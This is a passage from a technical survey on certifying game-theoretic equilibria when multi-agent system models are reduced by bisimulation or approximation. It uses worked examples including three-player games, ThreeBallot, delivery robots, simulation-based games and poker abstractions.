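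But such a check can raise false alarms. Suppose the six-state game is the real system, and its agents see only the state s₁ after either deviation. The same check finds the same equilibrium and again rejects the certificate. However, these agents cannot play that equilibrium, because player 3 cannot tell who deviated. All their equilibria lead to s₅, and G ¬h is true in every one.

These two systems have the same quotient, but the universal certificate is true for only one of them, so no method that uses only the quotient can give the correct answer for both. The systems differ in what the agents can remember about a deviation, and merging removed that information.

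The quotient alone cannot give tighter bounds than those in the chain. Any game M′ in which no two states are bisimilar is its own quotient. If M′ is also the real system, the run-based equilibrium computations are exactly R(M′), the lower bound. One can also build a larger system in which each state records the last joint action but the labels do not. Merging bisimilar states deletes this record, so the quotient is again M′. Agents in the larger system can read every past joint action from the states, so their run-based equilibrium computations are exactly C(M′), the upper bound. Therefore, whenever a computation-based check raises a false alarm, some other system with the same quotient has the problem it reports.

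### Combining the two checks

An engineer who knows only the quotient can run both checks on it. For a universal certificate, there are three possible results:

| Run-based check on M′ | Computation-based check on M′ | Conclusion about run-based equilibria of M |
|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | some equilibrium violates φ |
| passes | passes | every equilibrium satisfies φ |
| passes | fails | the quotient does not settle the question |

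The fourth combination cannot occur, because C(M′) contains R(M′). In the second row, the engineer still has to rule out a vacuous certificate. If M′ has a run-based equilibrium, so does M, and the certificate covers at least one equilibrium. If M′ has no computation-based equilibrium, M has no run-based one, and the certificate is vacuous. If M′ has computation-based equilibria but no run-based ones, the quotient does not determine whether M has a run-based one.

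For an existential certificate, the two checks swap roles. A yes from the run-based check is reliable, and so is a no from the computation-based check. If the run-based check returns no and the computation-based check returns yes, the question is open.

The extended game falls into the third row of the table. One way to proceed from there is to undo some of the merging. Let N be a partial reduction, in which only some of the bisimilar states of M are merged. The proof of the middle inclusion works for N as well, because a history of M determines a history of N, which in turn determines a history of M′. Hence

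R(M′) ⊆ R(N) ⊆ R(M).

Each time the engineer separates some states and repeats the run-based check, the check covers at least as many of the real equilibria as before. If the check finds an equilibrium that violates φ, that equilibrium exists in the real system and the search can stop. In the extended game, separating s₁ from s₁′ is enough to reveal the hazardous equilibrium.

Separating states is less effective at dismissing an alarm. All these reductions are bisimilar, so C(N) = C(M′), and the computation-based check fails however many states the engineer separates. The engineer therefore has to rely on the run-based check, whose approval is conclusive only if N has lost no run-based equilibria. As in the labelling procedure, it is enough that N never merges two different successors of the same reachable state of M.

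The engineer can also settle for a weaker claim that needs no further separation. Merging can destroy a run-based equilibrium only if at least two players miss their goals in it. Let ψ be the LTL formula which states that at most one player misses its goal:

ψ = ⋁ᵢ ⋀_{j≠i} γⱼ.

Every run-based equilibrium computation of M that satisfies ψ is also a run-based equilibrium computation of M′. So if the universal certificate for ψ → φ passes a run-based check on M′, it is sound for M. It guarantees φ in every equilibrium in which at most one player misses its goal, but does not cover equilibria in which two or more do. Whether that is enough depends on the property. It does not help in the extended game, because players 1 and 2 both miss their goals whenever the play reaches the hazard.

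## What changes with randomness and hidden information?

In a deterministic game, every equilibrium of the quotient is also an equilibrium of the real system, but the real system may have others. Real agents often randomise to be unpredictable, their messages get lost with some probability, and each agent sees only part of the system. Equilibria of the quotient still carry over when players randomise and moves involve chance. But universal certificates become harder to obtain, because merging can now remove equilibria even with two players.

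### The three-player game with randomised strategies

A randomised strategy gives a probability distribution over actions after each history, and the players draw their actions independently. Each player now tries to maximise the probability of achieving its goal.

The merged three-player game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, but it has one in randomised strategies. Player 1 starts with b and player 2 with a, which leads to s₁ whatever player 3 does. At s₁, players 1 and 2 each choose between a and b with equal probability, and player 3 chooses each of its four actions with probability 1/4. Player 3 guesses correctly half the time. It tries to guess a given player's letter half the time and is wrong in half of those cases, so players 1 and 2 each win with probability 1/4.

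No player gains by deviating. At s₁, each player does equally well with every action. At the start, player 1 and player 2 can each deviate only by switching to the other's letter, which leads to s₄ and certain failure.

An equilibrium had to exist here, because the game ends after two steps. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, note that working backwards from the last step always finds an equilibrium if the number of steps is fixed. A universal certificate for such a game is therefore never vacuous. Without a fixed limit, it is an open question whether an equilibrium always exists, even if every player only wants to reach a target. A published two-player example that supposedly had no equilibrium turned out to be flawed.

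Both versions of the game now have equilibria, but their outcomes differ. The larger game's original equilibrium, in which player 3 wins for certain, still holds. Randomising doesn't help a player who deviates, because player 3's response rules out p if player 1 deviates and q if player 2 does.

The merged game has no such equilibrium. Suppose players 1 and 2 always start with the same letter, and let α, β, α′ and β′ be the probabilities with which player 3 would play a, b, a′ and b′ at s₁. Player 1 could deviate to s₁ and win with probability max(α, β), or player 2 could deviate and win with probability max(α′, β′). The four probabilities sum to 1, so the two maxima sum to at least 1/2. At least one of these players can therefore raise its chance of winning from 0 to 1/4 or more.

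In fact, player 3 wins with probability at most 3/4 in every equilibrium of the merged game:

1. At s₁, players 1 and 2 must both choose evenly between their letters. If player 3 sometimes guesses at a player who favours one letter, it guesses only that letter, and the player gains by switching to the other. If player 3 never guesses at that player, it wins only half the time by guessing at the other one, and would do better to guess the favoured letter.
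2. Player 3 therefore wins exactly half the time from s₁, and at least one of players 1 and 2 wins with positive probability there.
3. That player wants to reach s₁. It can do so with probability at least 1/2, by starting with the letter that the other player is less likely to choose.

Suppose again that s₄ is hazardous. Then the claim "the hazard occurs with probability at most 3/4" is true in every equilibrium of the merged game but false in the real game.

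### Merging states in games of chance

In a stochastic game, a joint action d at state s leads to state u with probability δ(s, d)(u). *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two users who share a wireless channel. If both transmit at once, their transmissions interfere and succeed only with some probability.

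Merging now has to preserve these probabilities. A probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence relation on states such that, whenever s and t are related:

- s and t have the same labels and the same available actions;
- for every joint action d and every equivalence class C, the total probability of moving into C is the same from both, so Σ_{u∈C} δ(s, d)(u) = Σ_{u∈C} δ(t, d)(u).

The quotient has one state for each class of related states. Its probability of moving from one class to another is the total probability that any given state in the first class moves to some state in the second. Ordinary bisimulation is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

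This relation is stricter than necessary for some purposes. *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics* (de Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues, 2008) studies two-player stochastic games in which one player tries to achieve a goal and the other tries to prevent it. It shows that a definition based on matching the probabilities of successor states can separate states from which each player has the same chance of winning for every goal in a large class. The paper's own equivalence compares expected values instead, and two states are equivalent exactly when these winning chances agree. But those chances describe what one player can guarantee against an opponent, not which strategies form an equilibrium.

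### Why equilibria of the quotient carry over

Let M be a stochastic game, M′ its quotient and f′ an equilibrium of M′ in randomised run-based strategies. As before, players can use f′ in M by looking up the merged states, but they now draw each action from the distribution f′ gives. These lifted strategies form an equilibrium of M, and every LTL property has the same probability in both games.

Published results come close to this statement. Brihaye and Goeminne proved a version for turn-based games without chance. *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024) lifts strategies in the same way, but for two players with opposed interests and for approximate merging. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, a player who deviates alone faces a Markov decision process, which is a one-player game with chance. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*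 (2023) cites a 2001 theorem by Ravindran and Barto on reductions of finite decision processes and a later result that a lifted strategy keeps its value. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) shows that reductions by stochastic bisimulation are "perfectly realizable" in the original process.

The closest result for several players comes from economics. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) group histories and call the grouping consistent if, whenever all the other players ignore differences within a group, each player has the same preferences about how to continue after any two histories in that group. This is why lifting works, although they use the condition to define a simple kind of equilibrium rather than to compare a game with its quotient.

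A direct proof covers strategies with unlimited memory:

1. If nobody deviates, every merged history has the same probability in both games. The players' choices depend only on the merged history, and the probability of the next merged state depends only on the current merged state and the joint action.
2. Suppose player i deviates in M to a strategy gᵢ, which may use the real states and past joint actions. Let g′ᵢ be the strategy for M′ that plays the average of gᵢ over all the real histories that fit the merged history, weighted by how likely each is.
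3. The probability of the next merged state is an average over player i's possible actions, so replacing gᵢ by g′ᵢ does not change it. The two deviations therefore give every merged history the same probability, and player i the same payoff.
4. If gᵢ were profitable in M, g′ᵢ would be profitable in M′, which is impossible because f′ is an equilibrium.

An existential certificate such as "in some equilibrium, the probability of a crash is below 1%" is therefore still sound. An operator who already has candidate strategies for the merged states can also check them on the quotient. For games with a fixed number of steps where each player tries to reach a target, Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete. Checking for the stricter subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, so probably easier.

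The equilibria that merging removes may still matter for universal certificates, because agents with long memories can respond to a past deviation. Maskin and Tirole's restriction would exclude these equilibria, since player 3's punishments depend on a difference between s₁ and s₁′ that affects nobody's future payoffs. Maskin and Tirole justify the restriction partly by simplicity and partly by the principle that "bygones are bygones", but they also say that more complex behaviour is worth studying.

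### A coin toss the players cannot see

In a deterministic game, a trace-based equilibrium remains an equilibrium even if a deviator can see the states. Gutierrez and colleagues prove this by having the deviator plan a single path in advance, which is impossible in a game with randomness.

Suppose a fair coin toss leads to one of two unlabelled states, heads or tails, and a single player then guesses the result. A correct guess leads to p, the player's goal. The two states are not bisimilar, because the same guess leads to p from only one of them. A trace-based player sees no labels and wins with probability 1/2 whatever it does, so all its strategies are equilibria. A player who sees the state can win with certainty, so none of those strategies is a run-based equilibrium. An existential certificate from a trace-based check may therefore be false for agents that see states.

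Computation-based strategies fail here too. This failure matters more because these strategies give sound universal certificates in deterministic games. A player using one remembers only past actions, so it doesn't see the coin either. A computation-based check would certify that p has probability at most 1/2, although agents that see states reach p every time.

Letting strategies depend on both past states and past joint actions, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues do, gives the right answer for the coin toss. However, it does not make universal certificates on a quotient sound, even with two players.

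### A coin toss the players can use

Two agents each decide whether to enter a deal. If either says "out", the game ends, and with probability 1/3 both achieve their goals. If both say "in", a fair coin toss leads to u or u′, which both carry the label d. Each agent then chooses a or b, with the same results at u and u′:

| Choices at u or u′ | Who achieves their goal |
|---|---|
| both a | player 1 only |
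| both b | player 2 only |
| different letters | nobody |

In the real game, both players can say "in", then choose a at u and b at u′. Each then wins with probability 1/2, better than the 1/3 from staying out. At u, player 2 loses but cannot win by changing its own letter, and the same is true of player 1 at u′. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium that always reaches d.

The states u and u′ are bisimilar, so the quotient merges them and the agents can no longer use the coin to decide whose turn it is. If player 2 ever chooses a at the merged state, player 1's only best response is to choose a every time, and then player 2 never wins. If player 2 never chooses a, player 1 never wins. One of them therefore cannot win after entering the deal and would rather stay out. The quotient has equilibria, such as the one in which both players say "out", but no equilibrium reaches d. The universal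 certificate for G ¬d is true in the quotient but false in the real game.

In this example, merging has removed a shared random signal. In real software, the signal could be the last digit of a request number, which doesn't affect the platform but lets the agents take turns. Seeing past actions would not help, since both agents always say "in" before they reach the merged state, and nobody needs to identify a deviator.

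The earlier test for safe merging checks whether any reachable state has two different but bisimilar successors. It still works if "successor" means any state that can follow with positive probability. The deal fails this test at its first step, and giving u and u′ different labels fixes the failure.

### Players who see only part of the state

An alternative is to put everything that any player can observe into the labels before merging. Suppose each player sees only its own part of each label and its own past actions, and always knows which actions are available. Then any choice of strategies gives each sequence of labels and joint actions the same probability in the real game and in the quotient. Every deviation therefore has the same value in both, so the two games have the same equilibria and both kinds of certificate are sound. In the deal, the coin needs to be in the labels only if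 the agents can see it. Otherwise merging is harmless, because agents that cannot see the coin were never able to take turns.

This makes merging safe, but hidden information can make the equilibrium question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every finite game. Belardinelli and colleagues recall that model checking ATL can be undecidable when players see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen. This already happens with formulas of the form ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ψ, in which players 1 and 2 see different things and must cooperate against player 3.

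The earlier construction that turned E-Nash into Non-Emptiness also turns these formulas into questions about equilibria in deterministic strategies. This time players 1 and 2 secretly choose the two extra variables at the start, so one of them can always gain by deviating when ψ is false. When ψ is true, only player 3, whose goal is ¬ψ, misses its goal. The strategies then form an equilibrium exactly when player 3 cannot make ψ false.

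The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ψ is true, so with three players it is undecidable whether an equilibrium exists. Merging states cannot make the problem decidable in general, because the quotient is another finite game of the same kind.

Belardinelli and colleagues avoid undecidability by studying memoryless strategies, in which a player's next action depends only on what it sees now. A finite game has finitely many of these, so a program could in principle try them all.

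### A bisimulation for one group of players

For a group A, Belardinelli and colleagues call two states part of the same common-knowledge neighbourhood if a chain of states connects them and, at each link, some member of A cannot tell the two states apart. A relation is a bisimulation for A if the following conditions hold in both directions:

- related states have the same labels;
- if q and q′ are related, and a member of A cannot tell q′ from r′, then it cannot tell q from some state r that is related to r′;
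- every strategy of A on the neighbourhood of q has a counterpart on the neighbourhood of q′. From related states, the counterpart can lead only to states related to those that the original strategy can lead to;
- if two states are related to the same state, they lie in the same neighbourhood.

The last condition was missing from the earlier conference paper. Belardinelli and colleagues show why it matters with a single player who must play action a on the first visit to a pair of indistinguishable states and action b on the second. A memoryless player cannot do this in the original model, but can in a larger model with separate copies of the pair for the two visits, because the state then encodes which visit it is. The conference paper's definition treated the two models as equivalent.

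With the condition restored, related states satisfy the same ATL\* formulas, provided the formulas mention no group other than A. This does not extend to equilibria. In the larger three-player game, suppose player 3 can tell s₁ from s₁′ but players 1 and 2 cannot. Relating both states to the merged s₁ then gives a bisimulation for each of players 1 and 2 individually. The original equilibrium still exists in the larger game because it uses only memoryless strategies, but the merged game still has no deterministic equilibrium. The relation is not a bisimulation for player 3, because s₁ and s₁′ lie in different neighbourhoods for that player. Checking the reduction only for the players who might deviate would miss this failure, because player 3 is the one who punishes them.

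### The ThreeBallot study

In ThreeBallot, each voter fills in three paper ribbons, marking the chosen candidate on two and every other candidate on one. The ballot box shuffles all the ribbons, officials publish them, and each voter keeps a copy of one. Belardinelli and colleagues model an attacker who is also a voter. Their formula for coercion is true if the attacker has a strategy for finding out how another voter voted. They also check anonymity, which requires that the attacker never knows this.

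They compare three models and prove that all three are bisimilar for the attacker. The full model includes every order in which a voter's ribbons may appear. The second model sorts each voter's ribbons into a fixed order, and the third also replaces the published ribbons with a running count for each candidate. For four voters and two candidates, the anonymity check gave these results:

| Model | States, approximately | Time |
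|---|---|---|
| full | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 440 seconds |
| sorted ribbons | 4.0 × 10¹¹ | 323 seconds |
| counts only | 7.8 × 10⁶ | 1.3 seconds |

For the coercion formula with hidden information, the model checker MCMAS crashed on the two larger models at this size and took 1.3 seconds on the smallest. With two candidates, MCMAS could check the smallest model with nine voters in about 140 seconds.

The smaller model sometimes took longer to check. With two voters and three candidates, the coercion check took 12.8 seconds on the full model and 29 seconds on the sorted one, which has about a thirtieth as many states. Belardinelli and colleagues suggest that sorting makes the ribbons harder to store compactly as binary decision diagrams.

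Finding the reduction is the larger difficulty. Deciding whether two models are bisimilar in this sense is NP-hard, so Belardinelli and colleagues designed the smaller models themselves and proved the relations by hand. Some harmless reductions also fail the test, because two models can satisfy all the same formulas for a group without being bisimilar for it.

The proof for ThreeBallot covers only what the attacker can achieve. An equilibrium certificate for the election would also have to show that none of the other voters could gain by changing strategy, and a bisimulation for the attacker does not establish this.

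## How much error can a certificate tolerate when the reduction is approximate?

Exact merging requires two states to have identical labels and probabilities. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, point out that an arbitrarily small change to one probability can stop two states from being bisimilar, which makes the quotient larger. An engineer who estimates the rate of lost messages from logs will hardly ever find two rates that match exactly. Practical reductions therefore merge states that are only nearly alike, or use estimated payoffs, so the players' payoffs in the reduced model are slightly wrong.

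An exact equilibrium check can be unreliable when the reduction is approximate. If a player is almost indifferent between two actions, even a tiny error in the model can reverse which one the player prefers, and this can create or destroy an equilibrium. A check can allow for such errors by also covering strategies that are nearly an equilibrium.

### Allowing for errors in the payoffs

Suppose the real game and the reduced model have the same players and strategies. Let uᵢ(f) be player i's payoff in the real game when the players use strategies f, and let u′ᵢ(f) be that player's payoff in the model. An ε-equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains more than ε by deviating alone. If uᵢ(f) and u′ᵢ(f) differ by at most d for every player i and every f, then every equilibrium of the real game is a 2d-equilibrium of the model.

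To see this, let f be an equilibrium of the real game, and let player i consider switching to gᵢ. Then

u′ᵢ(f₋ᵢ, gᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(f₋ᵢ, gᵢ) + d ≤ uᵢ(f) + d ≤ u′ᵢ(f) + 2d.

The middle step holds because f is an equilibrium of the real game, and the other two follow from the bound on the payoffs. If the bound holds for deterministic strategies, it also holds for randomised ones, because their payoffs are averages of the deterministic payoffs.

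Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove the result in both directions. Write NE_ε(G) for the ε-equilibria of G. If G is the real game and G′ the model, then

NE(G) ⊆ NE_2d(G′) ⊆ NE_4d(G).

The first inclusion gives sound universal certificates. If every 2d-equilibrium of the model satisfies φ, so does every equilibrium of the real game, provided φ holds for the same strategies in both. The second inclusion limits false alarms. If the wider check finds strategies that violate φ, they may not be an equilibrium of the real game, but no agent in that game could gain more than 4d by changing strategy alone. Such an alarm can still matter, because real agents may not pursue small gains. If the agents are known to settle for anything within η of their best payoff, the same proof shows that the check should cover all (η + 2d)-equilibria.

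Existential certificates become weaker. An equilibrium of the model that satisfies φ is a 2d-equilibrium of the real game, but the real game may have no exact equilibrium that satisfies φ. A 2d-equilibrium may be enough for an operator who installs the strategies and expects nobody to rewrite an agent for a gain of at most 2d.

The lemma is useful only if payoffs can differ by small amounts, as probabilities and averages can. In a deterministic game whose goals are either met or missed, payoffs are 0 or 1, so any error is an error of 1. The lemma then guarantees only that no player can gain more than 2 by changing strategy, which is true for any choice of strategies.

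### An unsafe outcome that the exact check misses

Two companies each run a delivery robot in a shared corridor and set its speed to careful or fast. A robot's payoff is the probability that it delivers on time. Robots with different speeds delay each other. Two fast robots sometimes collide, so the building's owner wants a certificate that they never both go fast.

| Speeds | Real game | Reduced model |
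|---|---|---|
| both careful | 0.80 each | 0.80 each |
| one careful, one fast | careful 0.48, fast 0.60 | careful 0.52, fast 0.60 |
| both fast | 0.50 each | 0.46 each |

The engineer knows that the model's payoffs are accurate to within d = 0.05. In the real game, "both fast" is an equilibrium, because a robot that slows down alone lowers its payoff from 0.50 to 0.48. In the model, slowing down alone raises the payoff from 0.46 to 0.52. A careful robot does better in the model whatever the other robot does, so "both careful" is the model's only equilibrium, even if the robots can randomise. The exact check therefore issues a false certificate.

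The wider check covers all 0.1-equilibria. A robot gains only 0.06 by deviating from "both fast", so the check includes that outcome and rejects the certificate. It still excludes outcomes with one careful robot and one fast one, because the fast robot would gain 0.20 by slowing down.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If the real payoffs for "both fast" and for slowing down alone were both 0.50, the model's payoffs could be 0.45 and 0.55. Slowing down would then appear to gain 0.1, which is twice the error in each payoff.

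We can also reverse the calculation to find how much error a certificate can tolerate. The regret of a choice of strategies is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone. For deterministic strategies in a finite game, a universal certificate is sound if d is less than half the smallest regret among the model's unsafe choices. Here that regret is 0.06, so the certificate would have been sound if the engineer had known the payoffs with an error of less than 0.03.

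When strategies are randomised, the designer has to certify an upper limit on the chance of the unsafe outcome, because a certificate that this chance is zero will fail. For example, if each robot in the model goes fast 10% of the time, neither can gain more than 0.02 by deviating, yet both go fast 1% of the time. A bad action lowers a player's expected payoff only slightly if the player rarely takes it, so any positive allowance for gains from deviating admits strategies with a small chance of the unsafe outcome.

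### Why a wider check does not rescue merging

Widening the check does not account for merging, because the lemma applies only when the two games share their strategies, and merging removes some. In the three-player game, every strategy available in the merged game gives the same payoffs in the larger one, so d = 0 and by the lemma the check needs no widening. But merging removes the equilibrium in which player 3 answers s₁ and s₁′ differently.

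Checking all 1/4-equilibria of the merged game, including those in randomised strategies, would have caught the hazard at s₄. The regret of going straight to s₄ is 1, the largest possible, when strategies are deterministic, but it falls to 1/4 if player 3 plans to play its four actions with equal probability at s₁. However, the payoffs give the engineer no reason to allow for a regret of 1/4 rather than 0.01.

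A reduction that merges states and introduces payoff errors needs a separate remedy for each problem. For a deterministic game, the engineer can use computation-based strategies to handle the merging and check all 2d-equilibria to allow for the payoff errors.

### Markov games with approximate rewards and probabilities

In a Markov game (also called a stochastic game), each player often receives a reward at every step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ < 1 per step. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan, 2021) compares such a game with a model that has the same players, states, actions and discount factor. The model's rewards may be wrong by up to ε, and its transition probabilities by up to δ in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

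They consider Markov perfect equilibria, in which each player's action depends only on the current state and no player can gain by deviating from any starting state. Every such equilibrium of the model is an α-equilibrium of the real game, with

α = 2(ε + γδR / (1 − γ)),

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards in the model. Payoffs are scaled by 1 − γ, so a player who receives the same reward at every step has that reward as its payoff.

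This is the 2d lemma again, with d equal to the expression in brackets. The rewards contribute at most ε. To bound the contribution of the transitions, we replace the real probabilities with the model's, one step at a time. Replacing the probabilities of the k-th transition changes a player's payoff by at most γᵏδR, so the total change is at most γδR / (1 − γ).

The bound is much worse when players are patient. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the allowance α is 0.038 for γ = 0.9 but 0.218 for γ = 0.99, because the same small error in the probabilities accumulates over about ten times as many steps.

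The theorem goes from the model to the real game, as an existential certificate requires. A universal certificate requires the opposite direction, which follows by exchanging the two games because the conditions on ε and δ are symmetric. R then has to be the range of the real rewards. As Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge, Markov strategies rule out tit-for-tat and other ways of punishing past behaviour. But the step-by-step argument does not need the restriction to Markov strategies. Both games have the same histories and therefore the same strategies with memory, and the lemma applies to these strategies with the same d.

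A near-equilibrium may not be close to any exact equilibrium. Subramanian and colleagues do not know whether the model's equilibrium gives payoffs close to those of some exact equilibrium of the real game, except in two-player zero-sum games. In those games, all exact equilibria give a player the same payoff, and the model's equilibrium gives that player at most α less. The paper also cites a result that almost all Markov games have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria and that equilibria of nearby games approximate them, but the result does not quantify how near the games must be.

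Their other results give the amount of data the model needs if its transition probabilities come from a simulator. With 1,000 states, two players with five actions each, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and an allowance of 0.1, the simpler of their two bounds requires about 26 million samples for every state and joint action for 99% confidence in the guarantee. The sharper bound contains a constant of at least 64, so it requires at least 1.3 million. Both bounds give sufficient sample sizes, so fewer samples may be enough in practice.

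Approximate merging only supports conclusions from the reduced model to the real game. If every state in a merged class has nearly the same rewards as the merged state, and nearly the same probability of moving to each set of classes, the averaging proof for exact merging still works, with the errors ε and δ entering at each step. An equilibrium of the reduced model then lifts to a 2d-equilibrium of the real game. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Whitt that also goes from the approximate game to the original and allows the two games to have different states and actions. Existential certificates can therefore survive approximate merging in this weaker form, but universal certificates may still fail, however small ε and δ are.

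### Games estimated from simulation

Often the analyst has a simulator but no explicit model to reduce. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys a method for this case that researchers have applied to auctions, markets and cyber-security. The analyst picks some strategies for each player, runs the simulator on combinations of them, and records the average payoffs in a table. The analyst then solves this table, called the empirical game, like any other game.

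Here the games being compared have the same strategies, so the 2d lemma applies directly. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* already contained one direction of it: that 2018 paper shows that an equilibrium of the empirical game is a 2d-equilibrium of the game behind it. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues add the direction that universal certificates need, and calculate how many simulations are enough. If payoffs lie in a range of width c, and the analyst estimates K payoffs from m runs of each combination, then with probability at least 1 − p every estimate is accurate to within

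d = c √( ln(2K/p) / 2m ).

Two players with ten strategies each have 100 combinations and K = 200 payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the analyst needs 1,798 runs of each combination, or about 180,000 in all, to get d = 0.05 with 95% confidence. With ten players, the number of runs per combination rises only to 5,804, but there are ten billion combinations.

*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) describes regret as changing by at most twice the largest change in the payoffs, and extends the two-way guarantee to other properties of a game that change at a limited rate.

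Finding one near-equilibrium can take far fewer simulations than ruling out all the bad ones. Wellman and colleagues describe an algorithm for two players with payoffs between 0 and 1. It picks any strategy for player 1, finds player 2's best reply, and then finds player 1's best reply to that. Player 1 plays its two strategies with equal probability, and player 2 always plays its reply. Player 1 therefore plays a best reply half the time, and player 2's strategy is a best reply to the one player 1 uses the other half, so neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching. With ten strategies each, the algorithm needs simulations of only 19 of the 100 strategy combinations, but an allowance of 0.5 is too large for most purposes.

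A universal certificate requires the analyst to find, for every unsafe combination, a deviation that gains more than 2d. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues reduce this work by sampling in rounds. For deterministic equilibria, they stop sampling a combination once the estimates show that some player would clearly gain by leaving it, and they prove that the two-way guarantee still holds.

These results apply only to the strategies in the table. Wellman and colleagues note that adding strategies can never reduce the regret of a given combination, so an equilibrium of the table may stop being an equilibrium once a player can use a strategy the analyst left out. Exact merging avoids this problem, but a strategy missing from a simulation need not resemble any that the analyst included. Universal certificates also cover only the real equilibria whose strategies are all in the table.

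### When a finer model gives a worse strategy

Making the model as fine as time and memory allow does not replace these calculations. Poker researchers took this approach for years. They grouped similar hands, restricted the possible bets, solved the smaller game, and used its equilibrium strategy in the real one. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested the assumption that a finer grouping gives a stronger strategy and found that it often fails.

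They used Leduc Hold'em, a two-player game with a deck of two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and after a round of betting the dealer turns over a shared card for a second round. The game is small enough to calculate exactly how exploitable a strategy is, meaning how much more it loses to an opponent who knows it than a player loses in equilibrium. They measured this in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

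In one set of experiments, players in the model could tell only some private cards apart and saw only whether the shared card matched their own. In another, players could bet any of 12 fractions of the pot in the full game but only a few in the model. The table gives the results for player 1's strategy when the same limits applied to both players.

| What the model lets both players do | Exploitability in the full game |
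|---|---|
| tell no private cards apart | 755.8 |
| tell a king from the other cards | 272.2 |
| tell all three cards apart | 359.9 |
| bet everything only | 238.0 |
| bet everything or the size of the pot | 373.3 |
| also bet half the pot | 185.4 |
| also bet twice the pot | 94.0 |

Letting the players tell jacks from queens raised the strategy's exploitability by about a third, and adding a pot-sized bet raised it by more than half. Adding further bet sizes then lowered it. A poor choice among several equilibria does not explain the result, because even the least exploitable equilibrium of the model with three separate cards had an exploitability of 357.7, still far worse than 272.2.

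A small matrix game from the same paper shows what goes wrong. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the numbers are the row player's payoffs:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the model contains only B and c. The row player plays B, which gets at least 5 in the full game. If the model also includes A, the row player switches to A, because it gets 8 against c. But in the full game the column player can answer A with d, which gives the row player 0. A does better than B in the model only because the model's column player cannot play d.

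Waugh and colleagues prove that, in a two-player zero-sum game, refining one player's reduced model cannot make that player's strategy more exploitable if the opponent keeps every option of the full game. The solver then chooses the strategy with the best worst case, and having more strategies to choose from cannot make that worst case worse. With such an opponent, exploitability fell from 219.3 when the player could not tell any cards apart to 69.0 when it could recognise a king, and to 55.2 when it could distinguish all three cards. In large games, though, even one player's full set of options is usually too much to solve.

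These results concern strategies carried from the model to the real game, so they apply most directly to existential certificates. They also undermine a common convergence test, in which an engineer refines the model and takes an unchanged answer as evidence that the answer is right. Separating bisimilar states in a deterministic game is different, because it can only add run-based equilibria that the real system also has. Jacks and queens are not bisimilar, since a queen beats a jack.

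### Error bounds for game trees

Later work has produced bounds, but under demanding conditions. *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) studies extensive-form games, which are game trees with chance moves and hidden information. Players in the original game must remember everything they have seen, though players in the reduced game may forget. The games may have any number of players, and the players' interests need not be opposed.

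Their main theorem is that the strategies in an ε′-equilibrium of the reduced game form an ε-equilibrium when carried back to the original game. Here ε is ε′ plus terms for the differences between the two games in payoffs and in the probabilities of reaching each part of the tree. This was the first such result for approximate equilibria of the reduced game, which are often all that one can compute.

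However, the extra terms depend on the strategies themselves and on each player's best deviation in the original game, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the error than for predicting it. To remove the dependence on the best deviation, Kroer and Sandholm also assume that, between positions treated as the same, any difference in the probabilities of matching outcomes comes from chance and not from the other players. Earlier bounds guaranteed this with a structural condition that the leading methods for shrinking poker games do not meet.

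They give an example of what can happen without such an assumption. After a fair coin toss, player 1 chooses left or right. Player 2 sees both the toss and the choice, then decides whether player 1 gets v or nothing. Player 2's own payoff is at most a tiny ε. The reduction hides the coin from player 1 only. In one equilibrium of the reduced game, player 2 gives player 1 v for going left after heads or right after tails. Player 1 cannot see the coin, so it expects v/2 whatever it does. In the original game it can see the coin and get v every time, so it gains v/2 by deviating. The positions that the reduction treats as the same have payoffs that differ by at most ε, and the loss of v/2 is still possible when ε = 0. In a second example, where two players have opposed interests, the loss is 1/2 and there is no payoff error.

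This is consistent with the earlier result that equilibria of a quotient carry over to the real system, because a quotient hides the coin from everyone, so player 2 cannot react to it either. The loss here arises because one player forgets something that another still responds to. An engineer who simplifies each agent's view separately, perhaps because each company supplies its own model, could run into the same problem.

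The bounds can also be loose. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reports experiments on a small poker game played with dice, where the theoretical bound was between one and a hundred times the measured regret. Strong play does not require tight bounds, however. The program Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, combined a reduced game with further calculation during play.

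All of these bounds go from the reduced game to the original. They can support an existential certificate about a near-equilibrium but not a universal certificate, because they do not show that every equilibrium of the original has a counterpart in the reduced game.

### Distances between nearly bisimilar states

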